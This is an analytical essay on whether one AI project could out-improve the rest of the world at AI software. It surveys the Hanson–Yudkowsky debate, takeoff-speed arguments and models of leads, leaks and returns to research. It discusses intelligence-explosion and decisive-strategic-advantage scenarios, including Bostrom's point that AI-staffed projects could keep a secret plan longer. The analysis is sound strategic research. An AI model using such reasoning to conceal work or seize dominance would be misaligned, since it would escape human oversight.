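# Can one AI team gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world at improving AI software?

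## What a decisive advantage at improving AI software would be

A project has a decisive advantage at improving AI software if it improves AI software faster than all other projects combined, and the others cannot catch up through their own work or by copying. The project could be a company, a government programme or an alliance. Interest in the idea has grown because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so the team with the best system may also have the best help in building the next one. People who have thought carefully about this disagree on whether it could give one team a lead that no one else could close.

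### What counts as AI software

Developers can make an AI system more capable by giving it more computing power, or compute. AI software progress is the improvement they get without more hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) count as software the algorithms that train a model, refinements made after the main training run, methods that let a finished model spend longer on an answer, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models write. They treat better chip designs and more chip factories separately, partly because the delays differ so much. Training a new top model takes about three months by their estimate, and refining a finished one takes much less, but building a chip factory takes years. Chip-making also depends on a chain of firms in several countries, whereas a single lab could speed up software progress largely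 on its own.

DistilBERT, a small language model, is an example of getting nearly the same result with less compute. It kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and about 3% of the training compute, according to Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). Its developers used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so BERT had to be trained first. Distillation is more useful to a follower than to a leader, because it takes little compute to reach a level that already exists but is a poor way to get past it.

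Progress can also mean a better result from the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of compute to train as the company's GPT-3 from 2020, but it does much better on a standard test of general knowledge.

Researchers measure hardware and software together as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. A lab whose software needs a third of the compute it needed last year for the same result has in effect tripled its stock of chips. The growth rate of software efficiency is poorly known. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and the published estimates that Epoch AI collected for the main phase of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. This uncertainty matters a good deal for whether one team can gain a decisive advantage, because a rival with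 year-old software could catch up by doubling its chips if the rate is at the bottom of Ho's range, but would need fifty times as many if it is at the top.

Software and hardware are also less separable than the definition of effective compute suggests, because some inventions save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that in a tiny training run, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced. In a run thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. Extrapolating from small experiments to the size of real frontier models, the paper attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to inventions that save a larger share in larger runs. The extrapolation spans some five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out the refinements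 that come after the main training run. If it is even roughly right, a lab with more compute will appear to have better software than a lab with the same know-how, and part of what looks like a research lead will come from having more chips.

### How it differs from other kinds of lead

A company can have the best product without having a decisive advantage at improving AI software. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 166 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but led on software engineering by 167 to 164. These scores describe the models on the market. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that researchers at the leading companies often work with new models before the public can, and warned that faster research could widen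 the difference between internal and public systems. Companies with nearly equal products could therefore be unequal at research. A firm may also sell the best model of the season simply because it spent the most on one training run, without being better at research.

The team with the most hardware does not necessarily have the best software. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. That difference is not a monthly rate of progress, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it reflects real software progress at all. But it does show that ranking teams by their chips can be a poor way to predict how they rank by results. Hardware still matters for research, because labs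 need compute to test their ideas.

A decisive advantage at improving AI software is much weaker than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that term means a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that even being far more powerful than an opponent isn't enough, citing the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A team could improve AI software faster than the rest of the world combined and still be unable to make any government do anything.

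A team needs a far smaller productivity gain to out-produce the rest of the world in AI research than in the whole economy, because AI research is a small part of the economy. In the online discussion of Bostrom's book under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of the world's output. He described one way a research lead could turn into general dominance, though he thought it unlikely. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity there is, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

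### Time lead and capability gap

Saying that one lab is "ahead" of another can mean two things. The time lead is how many months pass before a rival reaches the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's software is than the rival's at one moment, given as a ratio. The capability gap can grow while the time lead stays the same, just as when two cars leave a traffic light a few seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. The later car passes every lamp post the same few seconds after the earlier one, yet the distance between them keeps growing.

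If software improves at a steady rate, a team that stays six months ahead of a rival also keeps a constant lead in capability. If progress speeds up, the same six months produces a wider capability gap, and the rival can fall further behind in capability even while shortening the delay. For research, the capability gap probably matters more than the delay, because what a team can discover in a given month depends on the tools it has then.

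### Three conditions

To gain and hold a decisive advantage, a team has to produce more findings than everyone else, keep them secret, and use them to speed up its research further. If it fails at any of these, the rest of the world can catch up.

Out-producing everyone else means making more software progress than all other teams combined. This is harder than being the best single lab. A lab with a tenth of the world's research input (human work, AI work and computing power for experiments) would have to use it more than nine times as productively as the others use theirs. Grace also pointed out that when most of a project's improvement still comes from outside, this suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace.

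Even a team that produced more than the rest combined would gain little advantage if its findings spread to other teams. Spillover is the part of one team's findings that others get to use, through publication, hiring, imitation or theft. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the economist Robin Hanson listed "info leaks" among the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The more competitors can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best one, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Epoch AI likewise argues that if many teams can easily replicate a breakthrough, another lab will soon catch up with the one that made it. Spillover can be unequal, since a secretive leader can still read what other teams publish.

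The remaining condition sets AI apart from most industries. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its main improvements to itself and repeatedly uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. In AI, this loop is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. This could let a team with a small share of the world's researchers out-produce the rest, which hiring alone would not.

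Writers set different thresholds for "recursive self-improvement", which causes confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it for something already under way. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The two statements are compatible if one treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree.

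A software intelligence explosion would be accelerating progress driven by AI improving its own software, without more hardware. This could happen without giving any one team a decisive advantage. Amodei describes the process as starting across the industry, and if several labs speed up together, they may all move far beyond today's AI while staying close to one another. Experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together in July 2025 reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

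The conditions also conflict in practice. An AI company that sells access to its best model earns money for more chips, but it also gives its rivals outputs to distil. UberTool could avoid this by relying on its investors' money and selling almost nothing.

### Where the question came from

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's argument did not involve rival teams. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them in late 2008, when they disagreed in a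 series of blog posts about whether a single project could race ahead of the world. After the two debated again in person, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that it was quite unlikely that "one AI team" could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within weeks. Bostrom's book brought the question to a wide readership in 2014. He asked whether the front-runner could shut out everyone behind it.

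These projects were hypothetical, but by 2023 a real company was presenting the idea to investors. AIwire (2023) quoted an Anthropic pitch deck, obtained by TechCrunch, as predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Because the deck was meant to raise money, it is weak evidence for anything except what Anthropic thought would persuade investors. It also refers to more than one company, and the leading companies could still compete fiercely with each other even if nobody else could catch up. Since then, the feedback loop has become a common topic in the industry. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research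 could lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What kinds of evidence bear on it

No single body of evidence covers all three conditions. Theoretical arguments can establish what would have to be true for one team to outpace the rest of the world, and can expose hidden assumptions in scenarios, but they don't measure anything. Mathematical models show whether a lead grows or shrinks, given the rate of spillover and how much progress extra research produces, but their results are only as reliable as those two inputs.

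Historical cases can show how long teams in other fields kept a lead and what ended it, but the comparison is limited because none of those teams had tools that could do the research themselves. For AI itself, statistical studies of past progress can separate what individual companies contributed from what the whole field had in common. Counts of researchers and computing power can help us judge whether any one lab could plausibly out-produce the rest.

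Measurements of how fast rivals catch up come closest to testing secrecy, but they don't separate copying from independent work, and they mostly compare models that the public can use. Evidence on whether findings lead to faster research comes from lab records and from experiments in which AI systems do AI research. Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to release of this evidence, which Toner and colleagues call "patchy".

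## Arguments from theory about one team against the world

Robin Hanson invented UberTool to test a general idea about tools. People use some tools to improve others, and sometimes the tools improve each other, as when engineers use computers to design the chips for faster computers. When Hanson and Yudkowsky opened their debate in November 2008, Hanson accepted that this mutual improvement can set off bursts of rapid progress. But most bursts soon run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he later listed them as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains also spread more evenly each time, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. So an investor in UberTool would need reason to expect another burst of that size, and also reason to think that one firm could keep the gains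 to itself.

### Engelbart's head start

Hanson considers Douglas Engelbart's team the closest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of building better computer tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. This head start on tools that improve tools was not enough for the team to pull away from everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

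In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ones. The small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, which a small team doesn't have inside it. Hanson argued that a lack of key insights wasn't what held Engelbart's team back, and he doubted that Engelbart would have done much better after a trip forward in time to see modern software. Anyone who expects a small team with AI to get far ahead therefore has to explain what makes AI different from Engelbart's tools.

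Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but for a different reason. He argued that Engelbart's tools sped up the visible parts of the work, such as typing and editing, and left the thinking to people. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for 20% improvement would be only 2%, and hardly any of that would help anyone invent the next tool. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler once, but then the gains stop because the faster version is no better at optimising.

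Engelbart's team also depended on the outside world for nearly everything it used. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it benefits from, a 50% rise in its own productivity speeds up that progress by just 0.5%, since the other 99% still arrives at the old speed. A few rounds of improvement don't help much either. Yudkowsky imagined a boost of 50% that leads to another of 10% and then one of 1%. Together they make the team about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to match a world with a thousand times as many brains. He thought an AI that did the thinking itself would be different, because it could take over more and more of the work that UberTool has to get from outside.

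We can't tell from Engelbart's story which explanation is right, because it is a single case, his funding ran out, and by Yudkowsky's account Engelbart wasn't trying to get ahead of the rest of the world. But both men accept that good tools for making tools are not enough by themselves.

### Many small improvements

Hanson also made a more general argument that doesn't depend on Engelbart. He distinguished a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill inside it. If AI gets better mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, they can trade pieces and build on each other's findings. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest. To support this, Hanson cited the economic literature on innovation, which he summarised as finding that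 most value comes from many small innovations and that big ones usually need many small ones to support them.

After the 2011 in-person debate, Hanson also described what would have to be true for him to be wrong. There would have to be many undiscovered insights into thinking in general, each powerful and each requiring a new kind of mind to use it. One team would find such an insight and build an AI around it. That AI would then look for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams shared their results. This would be almost exactly a decisive advantage at improving AI software. Hanson would not count the speed of computer chips or an AI's ability to edit its own code as an advantage, because every competing team has those.

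Hanson thought the required run of insights very unlikely. Even twenty of them, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its power only about a million times, which he called "nowhere near enough". But he was asking what it would take to conquer the world, for which he guessed about sixty doublings. To out-produce everyone else in AI research, a team with 1% of the world's research input has to be more than 99 times as productive per unit of input. If each insight doubled research output, seven of Hanson's twenty would be enough, giving a factor of 128, so he could be right about world conquest and still be wrong about a lead in AI research.

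### Feedback from better AI to better research

Yudkowsky's case for a single runaway project combines these premises:

- Intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and good architecture comes mostly from deep insights.
- Past a certain level of ability, an AI can use each improvement to itself straight away in looking for the next one.
- AI designs differ so much that an improvement stays with the project that found it.

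If all of this holds, the first project to reach the critical level improves faster and faster while the others gain almost nothing from its work, so a short head start grows into an enormous one.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains the feedback using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction grows or dies away depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not come out after a delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*.

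For AI, the corresponding number, *k*, is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle", in which *k* is below one because each further gain takes exponentially more computing. With *k* just above one, AI would speed up economic growth gradually, and no single AI would contribute more than a small fraction of the progress. He took this to be roughly Hanson's view. With *k* well above one and short delays between improvements, the first AI to start improving would get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the reactor illustrates these cases but is not evidence for any of them.

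His evidence for a high *k* came from human evolution. Evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each step towards the modern human mind, and a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He also pointed out that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Natural selection produced human minds without foresight, so an AI less clever than a human computer scientist might still start improving itself if it could try far more changes.

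Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet total growth is usually still steady and exponential. A model that includes only two of these factors, lets each accelerate the other and leaves out diminishing returns can produce infinite growth. He accepted that human minds have flaws, but argued that knowing the flaws doesn't teach you how to build a mind, just as knowing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach you how to make a car. He also disagreed about why humans outdid chimpanzees. He credited language, which let people accumulate discoveries and pass them on, while chimpanzees couldn't copy those discoveries.

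Yudkowsky made a similar point about copying. The genetic changes that made our ancestors cleverer never got into the chimpanzee gene pool, so the gap kept widening. Countries, however, can copy each other. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced. Both men therefore think that leaders in the past pulled far ahead when others couldn't copy them. They disagreed about whether rival AI projects would be able to copy the leader, as China could, or unable to, like the chimpanzees.

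### Whether rivals can use each other's improvements

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned, because researchers were working on designs with almost nothing in common. If two AIs each saw an apple and formed their own concept of it, they would in effect be thinking in different languages, so it would be easier to give the second AI the same pictures and let it learn for itself than to transfer what the first had learned. A code change written for one design wouldn't fit another either. He thought AIs clever enough to translate would already be able to do AI theory, and by then the takeoff would have started.

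Hanson replied that almost every technology begins with a confusing variety of designs, and cited steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, they settle on a few standard approaches. Commercial developers try much harder than academic visionaries to make their systems compatible, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share improvements.

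Yudkowsky later set out two extreme cases, which differ in several ways at once.

| | One project pulls ahead | The field advances together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange code or learned knowledge | Similar enough to exchange both |
| Research results | Leading projects keep most of them secret | Developers publish or sell nearly all of them |
| Serious projects | Few | Very many |
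| Main source of a project's progress | Its own AI | The rest of the field |
| Small leads | A late burst of progress widens them | Followers close them by importing cheap knowledge |

The real outcome could mix the two columns. Secrecy depends partly on what a discovery is worth to its owner. Most inventors do better by selling to many customers, but someone who can use a discovery to make much larger ones within days has no reason to sell it. Yudkowsky thought that a high enough return would put one team decisively ahead whatever the other conditions were. If one trick led to superintelligence in five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. In a less extreme case, a late burst of progress could turn a seven-day lead into a very large gap in ability.

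He still expected one project to pull ahead, mostly because he expected large returns from feedback. But he had given ground on incompatible designs. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this and Hanson's argument about standards moved him "significantly" towards taking the shared scenario seriously. He also allowed that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it, for instance by giving one project enough money, computing power and talented staff.

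Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over how long a project could stay hidden. Hanson noted that if the explosion took two years and others could see it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has happened before. In a contest over research, rivals could also use the year after discovery to copy the AI.

### The speed of the transition

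In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If it takes ten years, the rival begins when the leader is only a twentieth of the way through, and the two overlap for most of the transition. Bostrom therefore expected a transition of hours, days or weeks to leave one project far ahead, and one of many years or decades to leave several in contention. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between. He used a table of past technology races to judge how far behind the second project was likely to be.

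He also argued that an AI project might leak less than other organisations. Employees have their own interests, and some reveal secrets or change jobs. A project that relied on AI systems sharing a single goal would have fewer people who could leak its plans, so it could pursue a secret plan for longer.

One difficulty is that, however fast the transition is, a rival could catch up at once by stealing the leader's software halfway through. Another is that the speed of the transition depends partly on the competition. A transition that looks sudden from inside one lab may look gradual if other labs have been getting useful work out of slightly weaker systems.

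Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there should be AIs that are mediocre at it. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of most inventions is easier to make than the full thing, so somebody usually makes the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform research would still speed research up a good deal. The world should therefore already be moving faster when the excellent AI arrives, and the front-runner would have to outpace rivals who also have AI help. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", though it would still be very quick by ordinary standards. He defined it as a world in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

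The obvious reply is that some technologies have thresholds. A reactor just short of critical is built almost the same way as a critical one, but it can't sustain its reaction. Humans and chimpanzees seem to be another example, since a modest difference in brains accompanied a vast difference in technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. AI developers do work directly on useful abilities, so they are likely to find and use the intermediate versions.

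This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it counts against a single leader only if the slightly worse systems belong to someone else. If a lab developed its best AI from its own second-best AI and never sold or published either, its progress could be perfectly smooth without helping the rest of the world.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could leave one project far ahead even if many others took part. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he accepted for the sake of argument that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. A country thirty years ahead of all others in industrial technology would have had a huge advantage. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent, and if it were a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months would be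 enough. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project in such a future would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The same arithmetic applies to AI software. A six-month lead makes a team's software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's if efficiency doubles every year, and 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month. But Kokotajlo's argument works only if the lead stays about the same length while software progress speeds up. If rivals also copy and experiment ten times as fast, a three-year lead may shrink to less than four months, leaving the leader no better off than before. The advantage grows only if some part of catching up stays slow. For example, AI may help a rival rewrite its software in a week, while the chips it needs still take a year to arrive.

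### What has happened since 2008

Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, surprised both sides. Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He had a higher opinion of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Language models don't need Cyc's database, and a single model can write code, translate and discuss medicine. Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI able to do a job like biological research would also have to be able to learn many other jobs, and that has held up much better. Hanson was partly right about content, though, because language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing.

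Yudkowsky expected ideas to matter far more than computing power. He rejected neural networks as a route to AI and made fun of people who hoped to hit the problem "with a really big rock". In 2011 he still imagined the first working prototype running on a 2 GHz processor, the kind found in an ordinary computer. Progress instead came from neural networks and more computing power. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet showed how much researchers could gain by training on graphics chips, and for years afterwards the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson had written in 2011 that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

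Yudkowsky's own reasoning implies that this dependence on computing power makes a runaway team less likely. He pointed out that Engelbart needed Intel for chips and a power company for electricity, and couldn't improve anything that others made for him. AI labs today can similarly improve their software without anyone's help, but they test their ideas on hardware whose supply they don't fully control. But the cost of computing has left frontier research to a small number of companies, which is closer to Yudkowsky's few leading projects than to Hanson's large community of toolmakers.

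People who have since assessed the debate disagree about who did better. One reviewer, writing about fifteen years after it began, credited Yudkowsky with rightly doubting Cyc and expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations (computer copies of scanned human brains). The reviewer favored Hanson on computing power and on whether AI developers could share their work, and put him slightly ahead overall. Some readers of that review thought Yudkowsky had the better of the argument. Others wanted to wait before judging, because both men had been talking mainly about a later stage of AI.

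Of these disputes, the one about sharing is the most relevant to whether one team can pull ahead. AI designs did converge, as Hanson predicted. Most leading models now use some version of the Transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Researchers can attach a language model to an image model, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters. Critics of the verdict replied that averaging generally works only when the models share a starting point and early training, and that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Both descriptions seem accurate. A lab can't easily copy what a rival's model has learned into its own, but it can adopt the rival's methods or train on the rival's outputs. A leader therefore has to rely more on secrecy than on incompatibility with other teams' systems.

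The reviewers also disagreed about computing power. One objection was that scientists in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers than with today's chips, because the papers would have told them what hardware to build. The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good architecture can succeed without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly in that way. Language models are much more general, and they depend heavily on what people have written.

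None of these scores settles the main question, because AI had barely begun to do AI research when the reviewers wrote. The acceleration Amodei described in 2026 was happening across the industry, which fits Hanson's picture of shared growth better than the idea of an unnoticed machine in a basement. But Yudkowsky said his argument would be just as strong if the whole process took two years rather than a week.

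### The facts in dispute

The arguments differ on several matters that people can investigate:

- **The size of insights.** Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten important insights stood between the AI of 2011 and the human level, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small ones. The Transformer shows that a single idea can bring a large gain. It doesn't show that one team can find several in a row before anyone else catches on.
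- **The strength of the feedback.** Everyone here accepts that better AI can speed up AI research. They disagree about whether the extra speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements and the time that experiments take.
- **The share of progress made in-house.** A lab that makes half of the progress it uses gains 25% from a 50% rise in its own productivity, against 0.5% for a lab that makes a hundredth of it. Yudkowsky expected AI to push this share up, and Hanson expected trade and leaks to keep it low.
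- **The owners of the next-best systems.** Christiano's argument tells against a single leader if rivals have AI nearly as good as the leader's. It loses most of its force if the nearest competitors to a lab's best model are older models in the same lab.
- **The time needed to copy.** Bostrom's front-runner needs the transition to be short compared with the delay before others follow, and Kokotajlo's needs that delay to shrink more slowly than progress speeds up.

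## Mathematical models of how a research lead grows or shrinks

We can use a model to work out how a team's lead would change depending on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, but not to find out how strong that effect is. Most published models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which research produces new ideas and ideas get harder to find over time. A simple version of the equation is enough to work out when a lead grows. The published models also include other factors, such as compute for experiments and limits on how far AI can improve.

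### The growth equation

Let A be the level of a team's software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed amount of computing, and let R be its research input. Then

growth rate of A = k × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast with the same research input. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research input speeds up progress. Doubling the input doubles progress if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because some of the extra work duplicates work already under way.

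Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to software research. This is how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Once AI does all the research, r also determines whether progress speeds up, because better software then means more research. The team's research input becomes proportional to A × C, where C is its computing power, and the equation turns into

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

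If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives an example of when progress fizzles out and when it speeds up. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and its first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling in efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes two researchers three months, the third takes four researchers four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half, later ones take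 even less time, and in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

### Two isolated teams

If two teams have equal, constant computing power and learn nothing from each other, a three-month lead remains three months. If software quality doubles every six months, which was Forethought's rough estimate in 2025, the leader's software is then 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If quality doubles every month, the leader's software is 8 times as good. Forethought guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI could do all the research.

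With a constant time lead, the capability gap closes if r is below 1, stays the same if r is 1 and widens if r is above 1. The table shows this for a rival three months behind, assuming that λ is 1 and that the leader's first doubling after AI takes over its research lasts one month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Capability gap when the rival's AI takes over | Capability gap three months later |
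|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 | Equally long | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 11 times | 55 times |

If r were 3, the leader's doublings would take 30 days, 19 days, 12 days and so on. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 81 days in total, so the leader would finish before its rival began, as in Bostrom's week-long transition with a six-month lead.

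In reality, software can't improve without limit. Davidson and colleagues guess that it could become about a trillion times as efficient, which is about 40 doublings, before it approaches physical limits. If r stayed at 1.2, the leader in the table would reach that point in about nine months and its rival in about twelve. The rival would eventually catch up, but for some of the time before then the leader would have vastly better software.

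Unequal computing power changes the time lead as well. If λ is 1, a team with twice as many chips gets through every stage in half the time. A rival that started three months late with twice the leader's computing power would catch up six months after the leader started, unless the leader had reached the limits of software by then.

### One team against the rest of the world

A team with 10% of the world's research input needs a ninefold boost that the others lack. Once AI does the research, the team could get that boost from its own software, because software nine times as efficient lets the same chips do nine times as much research. A ninefold gain is a little over three doublings, so the team would need a time lead of 19 months if efficiency doubles every six months, or just over three months if it doubles every month.

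Even then, the team would only match the rest of the world's research input. Its software would still improve more slowly in percentage terms, because the team has already made the easier improvements that the others are still finding. For its software to improve as fast as everyone else's, the capability gap has to reach 9^(r/(r−1)), which is 27 if r is 3, 81 if r is 2, and more than 500,000 if r is 1.2. If r is 1 or less, no gap is large enough.

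A larger share of the world's research input helps a team a lot. For a team with 30% of that input and an r of 2, a gap of between five and six would be enough. But a small team with no other advantage is unlikely to outrun a world that pools its research, unless r is well above 1.

### Leaks in both directions

Real teams do learn from each other. Suppose one team makes *a* findings a month and the rest of the world makes *b*, all equally valuable. The team receives a share σ (sigma) of the others' findings and leaks a share τ (tau) of its own. It gains a + σb findings a month, and the others gain b + τa. If both sides start level, the team pulls ahead when

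a × (1 − τ) > b × (1 − σ)

In other words, to pull ahead, the team has to keep more findings secret from the others than they keep secret from it. Suppose the team makes 25 findings a month and the others make 75, so *a* is a third of *b*. If the team learns 80% of the others' findings and they learn 20% of its own, the team gains 85 findings a month and the others gain 80. The team pulls ahead although it makes only a quarter of all findings. If each side learns the same share of the other's findings, the team has to make more than half of all findings to pull ahead.

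A secretive lab in an open field therefore has a big advantage, but the others can take it away by publishing less. If the team in the example learned only 20% of the others' findings, it would get 40 findings a month while the others still got 80. A team that makes 10% of all findings and leaks a fifth of them would have to learn more than 91% of what everyone else discovers to gain findings faster than they do.

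Treating the rest of the world as a single team makes it look stronger than it is. Rival companies also keep secrets from each other, and they often discover the same things separately. If half of their work repeats the other half, a team with a tenth of the world's research input needs a 4.5-fold boost instead of a ninefold one. But some rivals could pool their work in response to a leader, by merging or through a government programme.

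The equation also leaves out the chance that one team makes an unusually large discovery by luck. It holds computing power constant, whereas a successful company can buy more chips with its profits. It also omits how long findings take to leak. If every finding reached rivals after six months, they would never fall more than six months behind for lack of ideas, but a six-month delay can still mean a very large capability gap when progress is fast.

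### Access to the leader's AI

The economist Parker Whitfill raised an objection about a different kind of leak. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast-following rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead. It would benefit from every round of OpenAI's recursive self-improvement without paying for any of the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8.

In the growth equation, the rival's research input would then be its own computing power multiplied by the *leader's* software level. With equal computing power, the rival would do as much research as the leader and have easier improvements left to find, so the capability gap would close whatever the value of r. If r and λ were both 1 and the leader's software were eight times as good, the rival's software would improve eight times as fast as the leader's.

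The objection assumes that the rival can use the leader's newest model for AI research as much as it likes. The leader could reserve its best model for its own staff and sell weaker or more specialised ones, or it could limit how much work outsiders can give the best model. Rivals might still steal the model and run it on their own chips.

How long the leader would have to withhold a model depends on its time lead. If the leader is three months ahead and sells each model three months after building it, customers get nothing better than the nearest rival already has. If it sells the model after one month and software becomes twice as good every month, the rival gets an AI researcher four times as good as its own. A leader with a short time lead could therefore sell slightly old models without losing much of that lead, as long as rivals can't learn much from the models' outputs.

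### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past rates of software improvement with the growth of research input. For algorithms in general, Forethought divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. This estimate is very rough, as Forethought warned, because most programmers don't work on better algorithms.

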